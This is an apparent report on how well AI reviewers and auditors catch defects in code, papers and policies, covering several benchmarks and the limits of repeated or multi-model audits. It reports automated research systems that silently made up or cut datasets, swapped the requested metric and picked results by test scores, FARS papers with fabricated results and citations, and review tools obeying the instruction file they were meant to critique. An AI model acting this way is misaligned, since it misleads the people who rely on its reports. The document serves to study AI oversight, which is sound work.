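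Changes to instruction files often get no substantive review. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026) examined 2,870 pull requests that changed instruction files in 2,246 popular projects. In about 72% of them, nobody raised a substantive point about the instruction file. Reviewers often discussed the code in the same pull request but ignored the file. The true share without a substantive point is probably higher, because the study included only pull requests with at least one comment from someone other than the author.

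Yang and colleagues then tested whether AI reviewers would raise the same concerns as human reviewers. They collected 1,912 concerns that human reviewers had raised and two coders had validated, and gave three AI review tools the same changes and access to the full project. OpenCode raised 3.9% of the human concerns, Claude Code 3.2% and Codex 1.3%. Together they raised 6.9%. The tools did best on points they could check against the project, such as a command that wouldn't run. They did worst on whether a rule was worth having, and none found any of the 38 references to things that had never existed in the project.

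These percentages are not detection rates as this report uses the term, because a human concern isn't always a defect. For example, reviewers can reasonably disagree about whether a rule is too trivial to include. The scoring also required the AI to raise the same concern in the same direction, and a third of Codex's reviews were dismissals of under 600 characters, which may reflect the tool's setup more than its model's ability. Still, most of the concerns weren't quibbles. Where the outcome was known, the developers who made the changes had acted on 71% of the concerns that all three tools missed.

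One possible cause applies only to instruction files. A review tool typically loads the project's instruction file as part of its own instructions, so it may follow the text it is supposed to criticise. Yang and colleagues report several cases in which a reviewer did this. Loading the file as plain text for review, and taking the reviewer's instructions from elsewhere, would avoid this problem.

Rules should be written as code rather than prose if a program can decide from the files alone whether the work follows them. In the LangChain project, a maintainer objected to a change that would have had an AI assistant check code for style and common mistakes when the project already had a program, called a linter, to do that. Human reviewers raised 20 such concerns in the benchmark, and the AI tools found one of them. In the office report, "give electricity use in MWh" can move into code, but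 "Don't present a mild winter as an energy saving" has to stay in prose because someone must judge why consumption fell.

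## How many defects do AI reviewers find in code?

Measuring a detection rate requires a set of known defects. Researchers who test AI code reviewers have built these sets by planting bugs, tracing user-reported bugs to the changes that introduced them, or collecting the points that human reviewers raised. The sets differ so much that an AI reviewer that finds 30% of one could find far more or less of another.

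### Planted bugs and CriticGPT

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes an early test at OpenAI of CriticGPT, a model trained to review Python code written by ChatGPT. CriticGPT belongs to the GPT-4 family and attaches its comments to passages quoted from the code. The researchers paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into ChatGPT's answers and to describe each bug as if they had caught it in review. They could run an AI critic on the altered code and were asked to check that it missed the bug at least once in three attempts.

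Contractors from the same pool then reviewed the altered code without help. They had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code, and typically spent about 50 minutes on each example. CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught substantially more of the planted bugs than the contractors did. McAleese and colleagues attribute this mainly to the contractors' shorter reviews, and also to gaps in their knowledge of particular libraries and the difficulty of some bugs. They think some people could surely beat the models, but these contractors were the reviewers OpenAI was using.

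The models also reported many more invented bugs and trivial problems than the human reviewers did. In one sample, the task was to open a file only if it was inside a folder called `/safedir`. CriticGPT correctly identified that the code checked only how the path began, so a folder with a similar name, such as `/safedir2`, would pass. It also reported that opening the file as read-only could create "unintended vulnerabilities", which greatly overstated a minor point.

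Some contractors were given a review containing CriticGPT's comments, which they could keep, edit, delete or add to. They often deleted comments but added them less often. Their reviews covered more of the serious problems than those of people working alone and had fewer invented bugs than CriticGPT's, but were no more comprehensive than CriticGPT's. The contractors helped mostly by removing false alarms and did little to catch bugs the model had missed.

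CriticGPT was also run on ChatGPT training answers that one contractor had rated flawless, most of which weren't code. When it flagged a problem, a contractor who read the critique agreed in 24% of cases that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without a critique, a second contractor gave a similarly poor rating to 6% of the "flawless" answers. The two figures aren't quite comparable because the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had criticised. Even so, CriticGPT found real errors that the first contractor had missed, although about three quarters of the problems it flagged didn't lead to a much lower rating.

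These results may not carry over to ordinary software. The code samples were short and standalone, and CriticGPT had been trained on the same kind of planted bugs. A version without the final search step learned to overlook types of error that were rare among the planted bugs. In a separate experiment, an early critic did not significantly help contractors choose between a correct and an incorrect solution to difficult programming-contest problems.

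### Bugs that users found later

Planted bugs can differ from the mistakes programmers make. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) instead uses real bugs from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 Python issues.

SWE-bench describes each bug and includes the fix, but a reviewer would have needed to catch the bug earlier, when someone proposed the faulty code. Pereira and colleagues therefore ran `git blame` on the lines that each fix changed, to find which commit had last touched each line. They then used GitHub's records to find the pull request behind each commit, and kept a bug only if it led to exactly one pull request. They also asked Claude Opus 4.5 to remove issues that a more careful review couldn't have prevented, such as requests for new features. This left 174 pull requests, each with one known bug.

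One of the code changes altered how Django, a web framework, turns addresses in a text into links. Web pages write the character "<" as "&lt;", so the same address can have two lengths. The new code measured the shorter form and used that length to cut the longer one, which left stray letters outside the link. A reviewer could have noticed this by working through one example.

Four models each reviewed the 174 pull requests in two ways. In the first, the model read the description and the diff, which shows the lines added and removed, and wrote its review in one pass. In the second, called Reflexion, it then looked for bugs it had missed and revised the review. Pereira and colleagues tested Google's commercial reviewer, Gemini Code Assist, through its ordinary GitHub app. Three AI judges compared every comment with the known bug, and the table gives the average of their results.

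| Reviewer | Known bugs found in one go | Known bugs found after revision | Comments judged useful (after revision, where there was one) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 28.9% | 33.0% | 89.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 23.4% | 33.7% | 72.6% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 14.0% | 21.6% | 68.6% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 7.1% | 13.4% | 61.2% |
| Gemini Code Assist | 8.1% | | 78.0% |

The best systems found about 58 of the 174 bugs, and Gemini Code Assist found about 14. These results are considerably uncertain because there were so few bugs. For GPT-5.2 after revision, the 95% confidence intervals under the three judges run from about 26% to 42%, so its result is indistinguishable from GPT-5-mini's. Both did better on bugs labelled high-severity. GPT-5.2 found 46% of these and 27% of the medium-severity ones, while GPT-5-mini found 49% and 26%.

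These figures don't show that AI reviewers are worse than people. Maintainers merged all 174 pull requests with the bug still in them, so any human reviewers had missed every one. The set excludes bugs that people caught at the time. Neither method let the four models run the code or use tools, and a reviewer that can explore the whole project, like Cloudflare's coordinator, might find more bugs.

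### Why a useful reviewer can miss most bugs

Gemini Code Assist's scores of 78.0% for usefulness and 8.1% for detection are compatible because they have different denominators. Usefulness is the share of comments that are worth reading, whatever they are about, while detection is the share of known bugs that at least one comment identifies. Suppose a reviewer writes one comment on each of 100 pull requests that each contain one known bug. If 8 comments identify the known bug, 70 make some other sound point and 22 are wrong or irrelevant, the reviewer scores 78% for usefulness and 8% for detection. A developer reading the comments would see mostly good advice and no sign of the 92 missed bugs.

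The benchmark labels only one bug in each pull request, so some of the 70 sound comments could be about other real bugs. The 8.1% is therefore not the share of *all* bugs found.

The usefulness score also depends heavily on the judge. The standard instructions told the judges to call a comment noise only if it was really annoying or unhelpful. GPT-5.4 rated 98% of Gemini Code Assist's comments as useful, while DeepSeek V4 Flash rated only 58% of the same comments that way. Their detection rates for the product were almost identical, at 8.1% and 8.6%. Deciding whether a comment describes a particular bug is apparently much easier than deciding whether it is worth a developer's time.

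Human judges also disagree about these labels. Three expert developers labelled 60 comments from GPT-5.2 as identifying the bug, making another valid suggestion or being noise, and any two of them agreed on 48% to 75% of the comments. Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the AI judges, matched the human majority on 72%. Its most common error was to label a comment that had identified the bug as another valid suggestion, which would make the detection rate slightly too low. Nobody checked the other two AI judges against people.

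The choice of cases could bias the detection rate in either direction. Removing bugs that review supposedly couldn't have prevented should make the remaining ones easier to find. But Claude Opus 4.5 decided which bugs to remove based on the issue and the fix, without seeing the original pull request, so some of the remaining bugs may not be visible in the diff. `git blame` can also point to a commit that only reformatted a line, in which case the reviewer was looking for a bug that the pull request didn't introduce. The bugs and their fixes have also been public for years, and a model that saw them in training could have an unfair advantage.

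The definition of a false alarm matters even more. The earlier version of the benchmark, *CR-Bench* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026), defined precision as the share of comments that identified the known bug. GPT-5.2 wrote roughly 1,600 comments after revision and found about 57 bugs. If one comment identified each bug, its precision by that definition would be about 4%, although the judges called 90% of the same comments useful. Neither number is a false-positive rate as defined in the first section, because every pull request in the benchmark has a bug and there is no sound work to flag.

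### Changes that human reviewers asked for

*SWR-Bench* (Zeng, Shi and colleagues, 2025) includes sound work among its 1,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects. Human reviewers had asked for at least one substantive change in 500 of them and none in the rest. An AI model extracted the requested changes from the discussions, and graduate students checked them. The researchers removed pull requests if a later fix suggested that the reviewers had missed something. They also matched the two halves by size of change so that a tool couldn't do well just by flagging the larger ones.

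The best overall combination was a tool called PR-Review running on Gemini 2.5 Pro. It found 23% of the requested changes and wrote an average of 1.1 false comments per pull request. About one in six of its comments matched a requested change. Another tool, Hybrid-Review, also gave the model reports from conventional code-checking programs. With the DeepSeek-R1 model, it found 28% of the changes but wrote 7.6 false comments per pull request, and only about one in 30 of its comments matched a requested change.

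Only 32% of the changes requested in the benchmark affected what the software does, and the rest were mostly about structure and maintainability. These functional changes are a better test of defect detection than the full set, and PR-Review found 41% of them with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 51% with DeepSeek-R1. Zeng and colleagues count any comment that the human reviewers hadn't made as false, even if it is correct. This probably explains much of the difference between their low precision and the high usefulness scores in CR-Bench-v2.

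Kumar (2026), in *SWE-PRBench*, treats such comments more generously. An AI judge sorted each one as matching a human reviewer's point, plausible but not raised by the humans, or fabricated (making a false claim or referring to code the model hadn't seen). Eight models reviewed 100 pull requests. When they saw only the diff and a short summary, they found between 21% and 31% of the issues that people had raised. Averaged across this setup and two with more context, each model's share of fabricated comments was between 19% and 42%. Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the newer models, found 30% of the issues, and 23% of its comments were fabricated. GPT-4o, a much older model, found only 22% of the issues, and 19% of its comments were fabricated.

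All eight models got lower overall scores when Kumar added information about the surrounding code and tests. Kumar concludes that the extra material distracts them from the changed lines and advises teams to provide only the diff. That seems too strong, because the models may not have seen some of the lines that people commented on. Each prompt had a budget of 2,000 to 2,500 tokens (a token is a short word or part of one), the average pull request in the full collection added 218 lines, and the system left out whole files that didn't fit. The experiment also provides little evidence about reviewers that can open files as needed.

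Both benchmarks also rely on human comments as a guide to what a reviewer should find, but a model can miss what people commented on and still find something they overlooked.

### What vendors count

AI reviewers are already in wide use, often on code written by the same product. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026), in *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, searched public GitHub activity from January 2024 to April 2026 for signatures left by AI tools. They found 2.83 million pull requests by AI agents, 248,641 (8.8%) of which had at least one AI review. In 208,145 of those reviewed, a product had reviewed its own work. The quarterly number of AI-reviewed pull requests rose from fewer than 100 in early 2025 to roughly 80,000 by the third quarter. The study tracked only AI reviews, so people may also have reviewed some of these pull requests.

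The study measures how much AI reviewers write, but not whether they are right. GitHub's Copilot averaged 2.35 comments per pull request written by Copilot and 1.49 per pull request written by other products. These averages don't rule out a product reviewing its own work leniently, because the two groups of pull requests could differ in size or difficulty, and the extra comments may be noise. The mix of comments also varies with the product that wrote the code. CodeRabbit, a dedicated review product, labelled 35% of its comments on Claude Code's work as suggestions for restructuring, against 10.5% on Copilot's. A usefulness score from one company's code may therefore not hold at another, even with the same reviewer.

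Vendors can easily count how developers respond to comments. Anthropic, for example, reports that engineers mark less than 1% of its reviewer's findings as incorrect. That is far below the 19% to 42% of comments that Kumar's judge classified as fabricated. Some of the difference is probably real, because Kumar's models answered in a single call, with no verification step like Anthropic's. But Kumar's judge classified every comment, while Anthropic's figure leaves out any incorrect findings that engineers didn't mark.

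Acceptance, the share of suggestions that developers adopt, is a stricter measure because someone has to act on the comment. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb cite research showing that developers accept only a minority of CodeRabbit's suggestions. A rejected suggestion can still be correct, but the developer may think the problem is too small to fix. Neither acceptance nor complaints can reveal bugs that the reviewer did not mention.

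Anthropic's other figure, which does measure detection, is that its reviewer would have caught a third of past claude.ai bugs. That is close to the best result in CR-Bench-v2, which also consists of bugs that people had missed. The match could easily be a coincidence, because Anthropic's bugs come from private production code and the benchmark's come from public Python projects, and nobody outside Anthropic has repeated its test.

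None of the independent studies tested a named model released since mid-2026, so current reviewers may do better than the figures below. The false alarm figures in the last column use different units, so they can't be ranked. A blank means the study reports no figure.

| Study | Reviewer | Material | Detection rate | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McAleese and colleagues | CriticGPT (GPT-4 family) | Short Python answers with planted bugs | Higher than paid human reviewers | More invented bugs than human reviewers |
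| Zeng and colleagues | PR-Review with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1,000 pull requests, half needing no change | 23% of requested changes, 41% of functional ones | 1.1 unmatched comments per pull request |
| Kumar | Eight models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100 pull requests with human comments | 21–31% of issues people raised | 19–42% of comments fabricated |
| Pereira and colleagues | GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini, after revision | 174 pull requests with one known bug each | 33% and 34% | 10% and 27% of comments judged noise |
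| Pereira and colleagues | Gemini Code Assist (model undisclosed) | The same 174 pull requests | 8.1% | 22% of comments judged noise |
| Anthropic's own test | Its automated Claude reviewer | Bugs behind past claude.ai incidents | About a third | |
| Selvanayagam and Ghaleb | Copilot, Codex, CodeRabbit and others | 248,641 AI-written pull requests | | |

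## How many errors do AI reviewers find in research and documents?

A code reviewer can often settle a doubt by running the program, but a paper or policy document rarely comes with anything to run, so the auditor has to judge from the text whether each step follows and each claim has support. A false claim such as "we trained every model on the full dataset" can be consistent with the rest of a paper, and the only evidence against it may be one line in a script that the auditor never sees.

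*AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun and colleagues, 2026) surveys the field up to June 2026 and reports that AI systems can write a complete paper for as little as $15. It warns that fluent manuscripts can hide unsupported claims, and that code can run without error while implementing the wrong algorithm.

### Published papers with confirmed errors

Son, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*, tested whether AI models could find errors that had forced scientists to correct or retract a published paper. They built a benchmark called SPOT from withdrawn preprints, with the reasons for withdrawal, and from PubPeer, a website where readers post concerns about published papers. They kept an error only if someone had identified exactly where it was and the paper's own authors had admitted it. This left 91 errors in 83 papers, all published from 2024 on. Of these errors, 59 led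 to a correction and 32 to a retraction.

Son and colleagues also excluded errors that a reader couldn't detect without outside material, such as an image copied from another paper or a mistake that only the data or code would reveal. SPOT therefore tests the easier case, in which all the evidence is in the document.

Each model received the full text and images of a paper and had to list every error with its location. A reported error counted as correct only if its location matched that of a known error and a second model confirmed that the descriptions matched too. The table gives averages over eight runs, and the last column shows how many errors a model found at least once in four attempts.

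| Model | Detection rate | Precision | Found at least once in four runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 21.1% | 6.1% | 37.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.1% | 3.1% | 25.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with extended reasoning | 6.0% | 3.0% | 18.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 6.0% | 2.8% | 17.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.9% | 2.0% | 3.3% |

At a precision of 6.1%, o3 wrote about 15 reports that matched no known error for every one that did. The scoring counts all the unmatched reports as false, although some could be real errors that nobody had noticed. Son and colleagues consider that highly unlikely, based on case studies with experts in mathematics and materials science. The experts found that the models made mistakes typical of students, such as failing to follow some calculations when the paper skipped steps and overlooking conventions of the field.

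The averages hide large differences between types of error. In four runs, o3 found 62.6% of the errors in equations and proofs but none of the duplicated figures. GPT-4.1 found 44.4% of the duplicated figures but less than 5% of the errors in equations and proofs. Duplicated figures made up 27 of the 91 errors, and a team that used only o3 would have missed all of them even if it had audited every paper.

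All the models in the table date from April 2025 or earlier, so these scores probably understate what current models can do. Newer models may not have improved equally on every type of error. o3 was the best model at mathematics and among the worst at figures, so a newer model with a higher overall score could still be poor at finding one type of error.

### Papers that don't match their code

Some errors show up only when a reader compares a paper with its code. *SciCoQA* (Baumgärtner and Gurevych, 2026) gives the example of a neural network whose layers, according to the paper, multiply their input by one learned value and add another. The code first passes both values through a sigmoid, which limits them to between 0 and 1. The description makes sense and the code runs, but anyone who builds the network from the paper will get a different network from the one in the code.

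Baumgärtner and Gurevych collected discrepancies between papers and their code from complaints users posted on GitHub and from reports by researchers who tried to reproduce published results. They excluded ordinary bugs, as well as differences in default settings that a user could change to match the paper. This left 92 real discrepancies in 72 papers, nearly all in computer science. To cover other fields, such as physics and statistics, they had GPT-5 plant another 543 by altering research code.

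Baumgärtner and Gurevych gave 22 models the papers and code and asked for a list of discrepancies. The best two, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 Mini, each found 43 of the 92 real discrepancies (46.7%). Baumgärtner and Gurevych describe the best models as precise. As with Gemini Code Assist's comments on code, then, a list of mostly genuine problems can still leave out more than half of the known ones.

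The models had particular trouble with details that the paper leaves out, possibly because they started from the paper when checking the code. An auditor that looks for each of the paper's statements in the code will detect a step that the code skips or does differently, but it will miss an extra step that the paper never mentions. To find that, the auditor has to go through the code and check whether the paper should have described each important step.

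The models also did worse on long inputs. The median paper and its code totaled about 57,000 tokens, and 73 of the 276 papers in the full dataset exceeded 100,000 tokens with their code. Performance was also worse on papers that weren't in the models' training data, and an audit of new research always involves such papers.

The 46.7% may therefore be too high for new work. The selection process could also have made the test easier. Baumgärtner and Gurevych asked Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 whether each candidate discrepancy was real, then reviewed the cases on which the models disagreed. This step helped reduce 124 candidates to 92. It made the labels more reliable but could also have removed genuine discrepancies too subtle for either model to recognise even when told about them.

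### Faults that only the logs reveal

Even the paper and the final code can agree when the fault is in a decision that someone made along the way. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, examined two open-source systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, which can carry out a machine-learning study from the first idea to the finished paper without human help. They looked for four faults:

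- choosing benchmarks on which it is easy to do well
- letting information from the test data leak into training
- choosing a measure of success that flatters the method
- running many experiments and reporting the one that happened to do best on the test data

The researchers invented the task, so the systems couldn't have seen the answers in training. The systems had to learn a hidden rule about rows of coloured shapes, such as "exactly three triangles, and the fourth shape is red", and use it to accept or reject each row.

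To detect leakage, Luo and colleagues randomly flipped 20% or 30% of the labels in the test data. If 20% are flipped, a method that has learned the rule perfectly should score about 80%, because it disagrees with every flipped label. A much higher score would suggest that the system had seen the test labels. Neither system had seen them, but both sometimes made up their own datasets or used only part of the one supplied, and didn't mention this in the papers they wrote.

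For the benchmark test, each system had to choose four of 20 datasets. The researchers gave each dataset a random five-letter name to hide its difficulty, shuffled the list, and showed the best previous score beside each name. The systems tended to choose either datasets with high previous scores, which were the easy ones by design, or the first few on the list. They didn't favour datasets on which their own methods did well, so this looks more like poor choice than an attempt to inflate the results. Their choice of measure also depended on the order in which the instructions listed the options, and they sometimes replaced the measure the user had asked for.

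The most serious problem was that both systems decided which experiments to report using an internal score that took the test results into account. They favoured experiments with strong test results even if the training or validation results were weak.

Reporting only the best of many runs is hard to catch, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a system tries 20 versions of a method, each with a true accuracy of 70%, on 1,000 test examples. Chance typically moves each score by about 1.4 percentage points, so if the scores vary independently, the best of the 20 will be near 73%. The paper reports 73%, and anyone who reruns that version on the same data will get 73% again. A reviewer would need a record of the other 19 runs to see that the result was partly luck.

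Luo and colleagues then tested an AI auditor on the systems' output. Given only the final paper, it correctly judged whether a fault was present in 51% of cases, about the same as random guessing. Given the logs and code as well, it was correct in 74%, and its F1 score, which combines precision and detection rate, rose from 0.48 to 0.75. The logs helped it detect poorly chosen benchmarks, measures and results, and the code helped it detect incorrect implementations and evaluations that didn't match the paper.

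The study covered only two systems, one artificial task and four faults defined in advance, so the 74% may not carry over to other research. The auditor was also wrong in about a quarter of cases. But the comparison supports Luo and colleagues' recommendation that journals require the full logs and code of AI-generated research, because an auditor can't make up for missing evidence by reading the paper more carefully.

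Logs alone aren't enough either, since only the program could expose Dong's 25 fabrications. What the auditor needs depends on the error:

| Error | What the auditor needs besides the document |
|---|---|
| A wrong step in a written-out proof | Nothing |
| An image reused from another paper | The other paper |
| A method that differs from its description | The code |
| A dataset that someone cut down without saying so | The code and the original dataset |
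| The best of 20 runs, reported as the only one | A log of every run |
| A security rule that nobody follows | System settings, access records or interviews |

A vendor that reports a detection rate for its auditor should therefore also state what material the auditor received.

### Automated ratings and expert reviews

Many AI reviewers of research also give the paper an overall rating, as peer reviewers do. *FARS* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) provides a rare comparison between AI and expert ratings of the same body of work. FARS is an automated system that wrote 166 machine-learning papers, at an average cost of about $1,120. Volunteers with peer-review experience, mostly PhD students, wrote 282 reviews of 140 of these papers. The Stanford Agentic Reviewer, an existing AI tool, rated 165 of the 166. Both the volunteers and the tool used a scale from 0 to 10, with 6 as the threshold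 for acceptance.

| | Expert reviewers | Automated reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Papers rated | 140 | 165 |
| Mean rating per paper | 3.23 | 5.00 |
| Papers at 6 or above | 16 (11.4%) | 3 (1.8%) |

The automated reviewer gave higher ratings than the experts on average but put fewer papers at the acceptance threshold of 6, because its ratings were mostly a little below 6, while the experts' ranged from 0 to 6. The experts' 11.4% acceptance rate is also inflated by papers with only one review, which make up 14 of the 16 accepted papers. Only 2 of the 95 papers with several reviews had an average of 6. A journal can't infer from the mean rating alone how many papers an automated reviewer would accept.

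The experts and the automated reviewer based their ratings on different evidence. The experts could open each paper's code, logs and raw results, and their instructions required them to check its claims against these. The automated reviewer rated the finished papers. The guidelines also differed, and the experts' were adapted so that short papers wouldn't lose marks for their length. The gap of almost two points may therefore reflect the experts' access to the code, logs and results as well as how strictly they judged the papers.

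For an audit, the problems the experts identified are more informative than their ratings. The experts recorded a breach of research integrity in 39 of the 140 papers (28%). Of the reviews that recorded a breach, 20 described methods or baselines that did not exist as the paper presented them, 16 described fabricated results, and 13 described invented citations. FARS had already run automated checks on its references, compared its numbers with the underlying files, and searched its drafts for unsupported claims. If the experts were right, this automated audit missed the problems they found.

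Tang and colleagues' study can't establish their claim that expert review with access to the code and logs reliably catches such problems, because nobody knows how many problems the papers contained. The experts also disagreed, with the highest and lowest ratings at least 4 points apart on about a quarter of the papers that had several reviews. Two of the named reviewers also appear to be FARS authors, although they wrote at most a small part of the 282 reviews if they kept to the suggested limit of about ten papers each.

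### Policies that cover part of a requirement

Businesses also use AI to check documents against a standard, and the auditor must decide whether a requirement is fully met. Saha and Shukla (2026), in *An Automated Framework for Cybersecurity Policy Compliance Assessment Against Security Control Standards*, tested a system called PACE, which compared the security policies of two anonymous organisations with 1,007 *controls*, or security requirements, from a catalogue published by NIST, the US standards agency.

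For each control, PACE searches the policies for relevant passages, and a model then labels the control as fully covered, partly covered or not covered. If a policy says that the organisation must periodically review who has access to its systems but not who does the review or how often, the control is only partly covered. If PACE labels it as fully covered, nobody is likely to fill the gap. Saha and Shukla call this false assurance. The opposite mistake leads someone to check a sound policy unnecessarily.

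Two security researchers labelled every control for both organisations and then resolved their disagreements. Claude 3.5 Sonnet matched their labels more often than the other seven models tested.

| | Organisation A | Organisation B |
|---|---|---|
| Fully covered, according to the experts | 110 | 130 |
| Partly covered | 421 | 437 |
| Not covered | 476 | 440 |
| Controls that the best model labelled wrongly | 94 (9%) | 152 (15%) |

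The model was 91% accurate at organisation A and 85% accurate at organisation B, but it wrongly labelled controls as fully covered much more often than it missed fully covered ones. The study's published averages for precision and recall, combined with the counts in the table, imply that about 40 of the roughly 145 controls it labelled fully covered at A had gaps (more than a quarter), as did about 60 of roughly 170 at B (more than a third). It failed to recognise only about 5 fully covered controls at A and 20 at B.

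The 40 errors have little effect on overall accuracy because they involve only 4% of the 1,007 controls. But so few controls were fully covered that these errors make up a large share of the "fully covered" labels, which an organisation would take to mean it has nothing to do.

Some of these errors are debatable. The two researchers also disagreed mostly about whether a control was fully or partly covered, and their rules told them to choose "partly covered" when in doubt. A more lenient expert would have accepted some of the labels counted as wrong here. The models are old, and newer ones may do better. Model choice made a large difference even within the study, where the four smaller models that ran on local hardware were right on only 35% to 52% of controls at organisation A.

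The way the system presented the evidence mattered almost as much. When Saha and Shukla gave the best model the policy collection without first selecting relevant passages, its accuracy was 55% at A and 52% at B. Accuracy rose to 70% and 69% when they selected passages but asked for the label, gaps and recommendations all at once. PACE did best by having the model decide on coverage before looking for specific gaps. These results are consistent with the study of papers and code, where models had trouble with long inputs. An auditor needs access to all the evidence and help finding the part relevant to each question.

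A relevant passage can mislead the auditor, because a passage about access reviews, for example, looks like proof that the organisation has covered them. In a sample of 200 controls from each organisation, the top passage was enough to support a label in only about two thirds of cases. In the rest, the auditor had to combine it with other passages, often from different documents.

Assessing all 1,007 controls cost about $85 and took just over four hours, so an organisation could afford to repeat the audit after every policy change. But the audit checks only the written policies. If a policy names the person who reviews access and requires a review every three months, PACE could correctly label the control as fully covered even if nobody had ever carried out a review.

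## What raises the detection rate, and at what cost in false alarms?

Automated audits are cheap enough to repeat, so a team that wants to catch more errors can run several and flag any work that at least one of them flags. It can also switch to another model, change the auditor's instructions or count less serious findings. Dong tried all of these with CrossAudit, and most changes that raised the detection rate also raised the false-positive rate.

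### Eight readings of the same program

Dong's main study used short Python exercises from two public benchmarks, HumanEval+ and MBPP+. A typical exercise has about 40 words of description and a six-line solution. Claude Haiku 4.5, which could see some of the tests, wrote two solutions to each of 540 exercises. Dong discarded the solutions that failed those tests and ran the rest against a hidden set, counting any that failed as defective and the others as correct. The auditor, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, then read all 110 defective solutions and a random 150 of the 910 correct ones without seeing the hidden tests.

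One reading flagged 10.7% of the defective programs and, going by Dong's figures, about 4.5% of the correct ones. Eight readings together flagged 30.0% of the defective programs (95% confidence interval 20.0% to 40.7%) and 16.0% of the correct ones (10.1% to 22.3%). The detection rates are low partly because the visible tests had already removed the programs with more obvious errors.

Suppose that in a batch of 1,000 such programs, 100 are defective, close to the share in Dong's set. One reading would flag about 11 defective programs and 40 correct ones, while eight readings would flag about 30 defective programs and 144 correct ones. The seven extra readings would therefore find about 19 more defective programs and raise over 100 more false alarms.

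Dong also pooled twenty readings from three models: eight from GPT-5.6 Terra, eight from Claude Haiku 4.5 and four from GPT-6 Astra. Together they flagged 48.2% of the defective programs and 36.0% of the correct ones. In the batch of 1,000, that means flagging 48 defective programs and 324 correct ones.

A team could try to reduce false alarms by counting only findings that recur across repeated scans. *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026), a security-scanning study by a company that sells its own scanner, suggests that this can work. Of the AI models' 158 findings that the company's scanner had also reported, 134 appeared in all five identical scans. Only 14% of the models' other findings did, although some of those other findings may have been real vulnerabilities that the scanner had missed.

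The same rule, requiring two readings to agree, would have lost about half of the detections on Dong's programs. The eight readings together flagged 33 defective programs, and 17 of these had a blocking finding from only one reading.

### Why eight readings found 30% and not 60%

If each of the eight readings had independently had a 10.7% chance of flagging any given defective program, all eight would have missed about 40% of the defective programs (0.893⁸). Together they would have flagged about 60%, twice as many as they did.

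The calculation fails because some defects are much harder to spot than others. Suppose each reading has a 32% chance of flagging a defective program if it is among the easiest third to spot, and no chance otherwise. One reading then flags 10.7% of the defective programs on average. Eight readings together flag about 32% of them, because they find nearly all of the easiest third and none of the rest.

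Real defects are less sharply divided. In this example the eighth reading would add only 0.7 percentage points, but in Dong's study it added 1.9, so the auditor was still finding new defects when the readings stopped. A defect that no reading has flagged may still be detectable. If each reading has a 5% chance of catching it, twenty readings will miss it 36% of the time. The pooled twenty readings left 57 of the 110 defective programs unflagged, and when Dong extended the pool to forty readings from six combinations of model and instructions, 32 remained.

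False alarms also overlap between readings. The eight readings flagged 16% of the correct programs, whereas independent readings would have flagged about 31%. The overlap keeps the total number of false alarms down, but it also makes agreement between readings weaker evidence than it looks. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026) describes an extreme case in which more than 80 AI agents unanimously endorsed a report of a security flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, even though some of them had been instructed to look for reasons to reject it. A single practical test showed that the flaw didn't exist.

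*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) puts a number on the problem for a panel of nine AI judges. If every pair of judges has the same correlation ρ between its errors, k judges carry about as much independent information as

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

judges with unrelated errors. The average correlation was 0.39, so nine judges were worth about 2.2. All nine were wrong on 51 items, where independence would predict fewer than one. Adding judges helps less and less, because the formula can never exceed 1/ρ, or about 2.6 in this case. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) derives the same kind of ceiling for any panel whose errors remain positively correlated.

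### Does another vendor's model make different mistakes?

Using a model from another company might reduce the correlation, but the evidence is mixed. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did pairs of accurate models, even from different companies. Some of the agreement between accurate models may come from mistakes in the answer key, which would mark their shared correct answers as wrong.

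*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that errors in forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77. Human forecasters' errors typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3.

*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports more encouraging evidence for using a second model. It examined questions to which a model gave the same wrong answer in all 16 attempts. Larger models made fewer errors that varied between attempts, but about as many of these consistent errors. A model is unlikely to catch a consistent error by rereading its own work. But when Qwen2.5-14B made one, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error in only 9.6% of cases.

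The 60% and the 9.6% are compatible. Kim and colleagues counted only questions that both models got wrong, and each question had just three wrong answers. Tan and colleagues included questions that the second model got right, and they used a much larger model. A second model can therefore catch many of the first one's errors, but when both get a question wrong, they may well give the same wrong answer.

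Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, compared pairs of reviews from the same model with pairs from different models. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces in Korean (code, tutorials and presentation scripts), and each was given five planted errors. Two Claude reviews, each in a fresh session, found 42.7% of the 150 errors, while one such review and a GPT-5.4 review together found 56.7%. But a single GPT-5.4 review also found 42.7%. On the pieces with complete data, two GPT-5.4 reviews found 52.4% and the mixed pair found 56.6%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The mixed pair may therefore have found more than the two Claude reviews because GPT-5.4 is a better reviewer, rather than because it is a different model.

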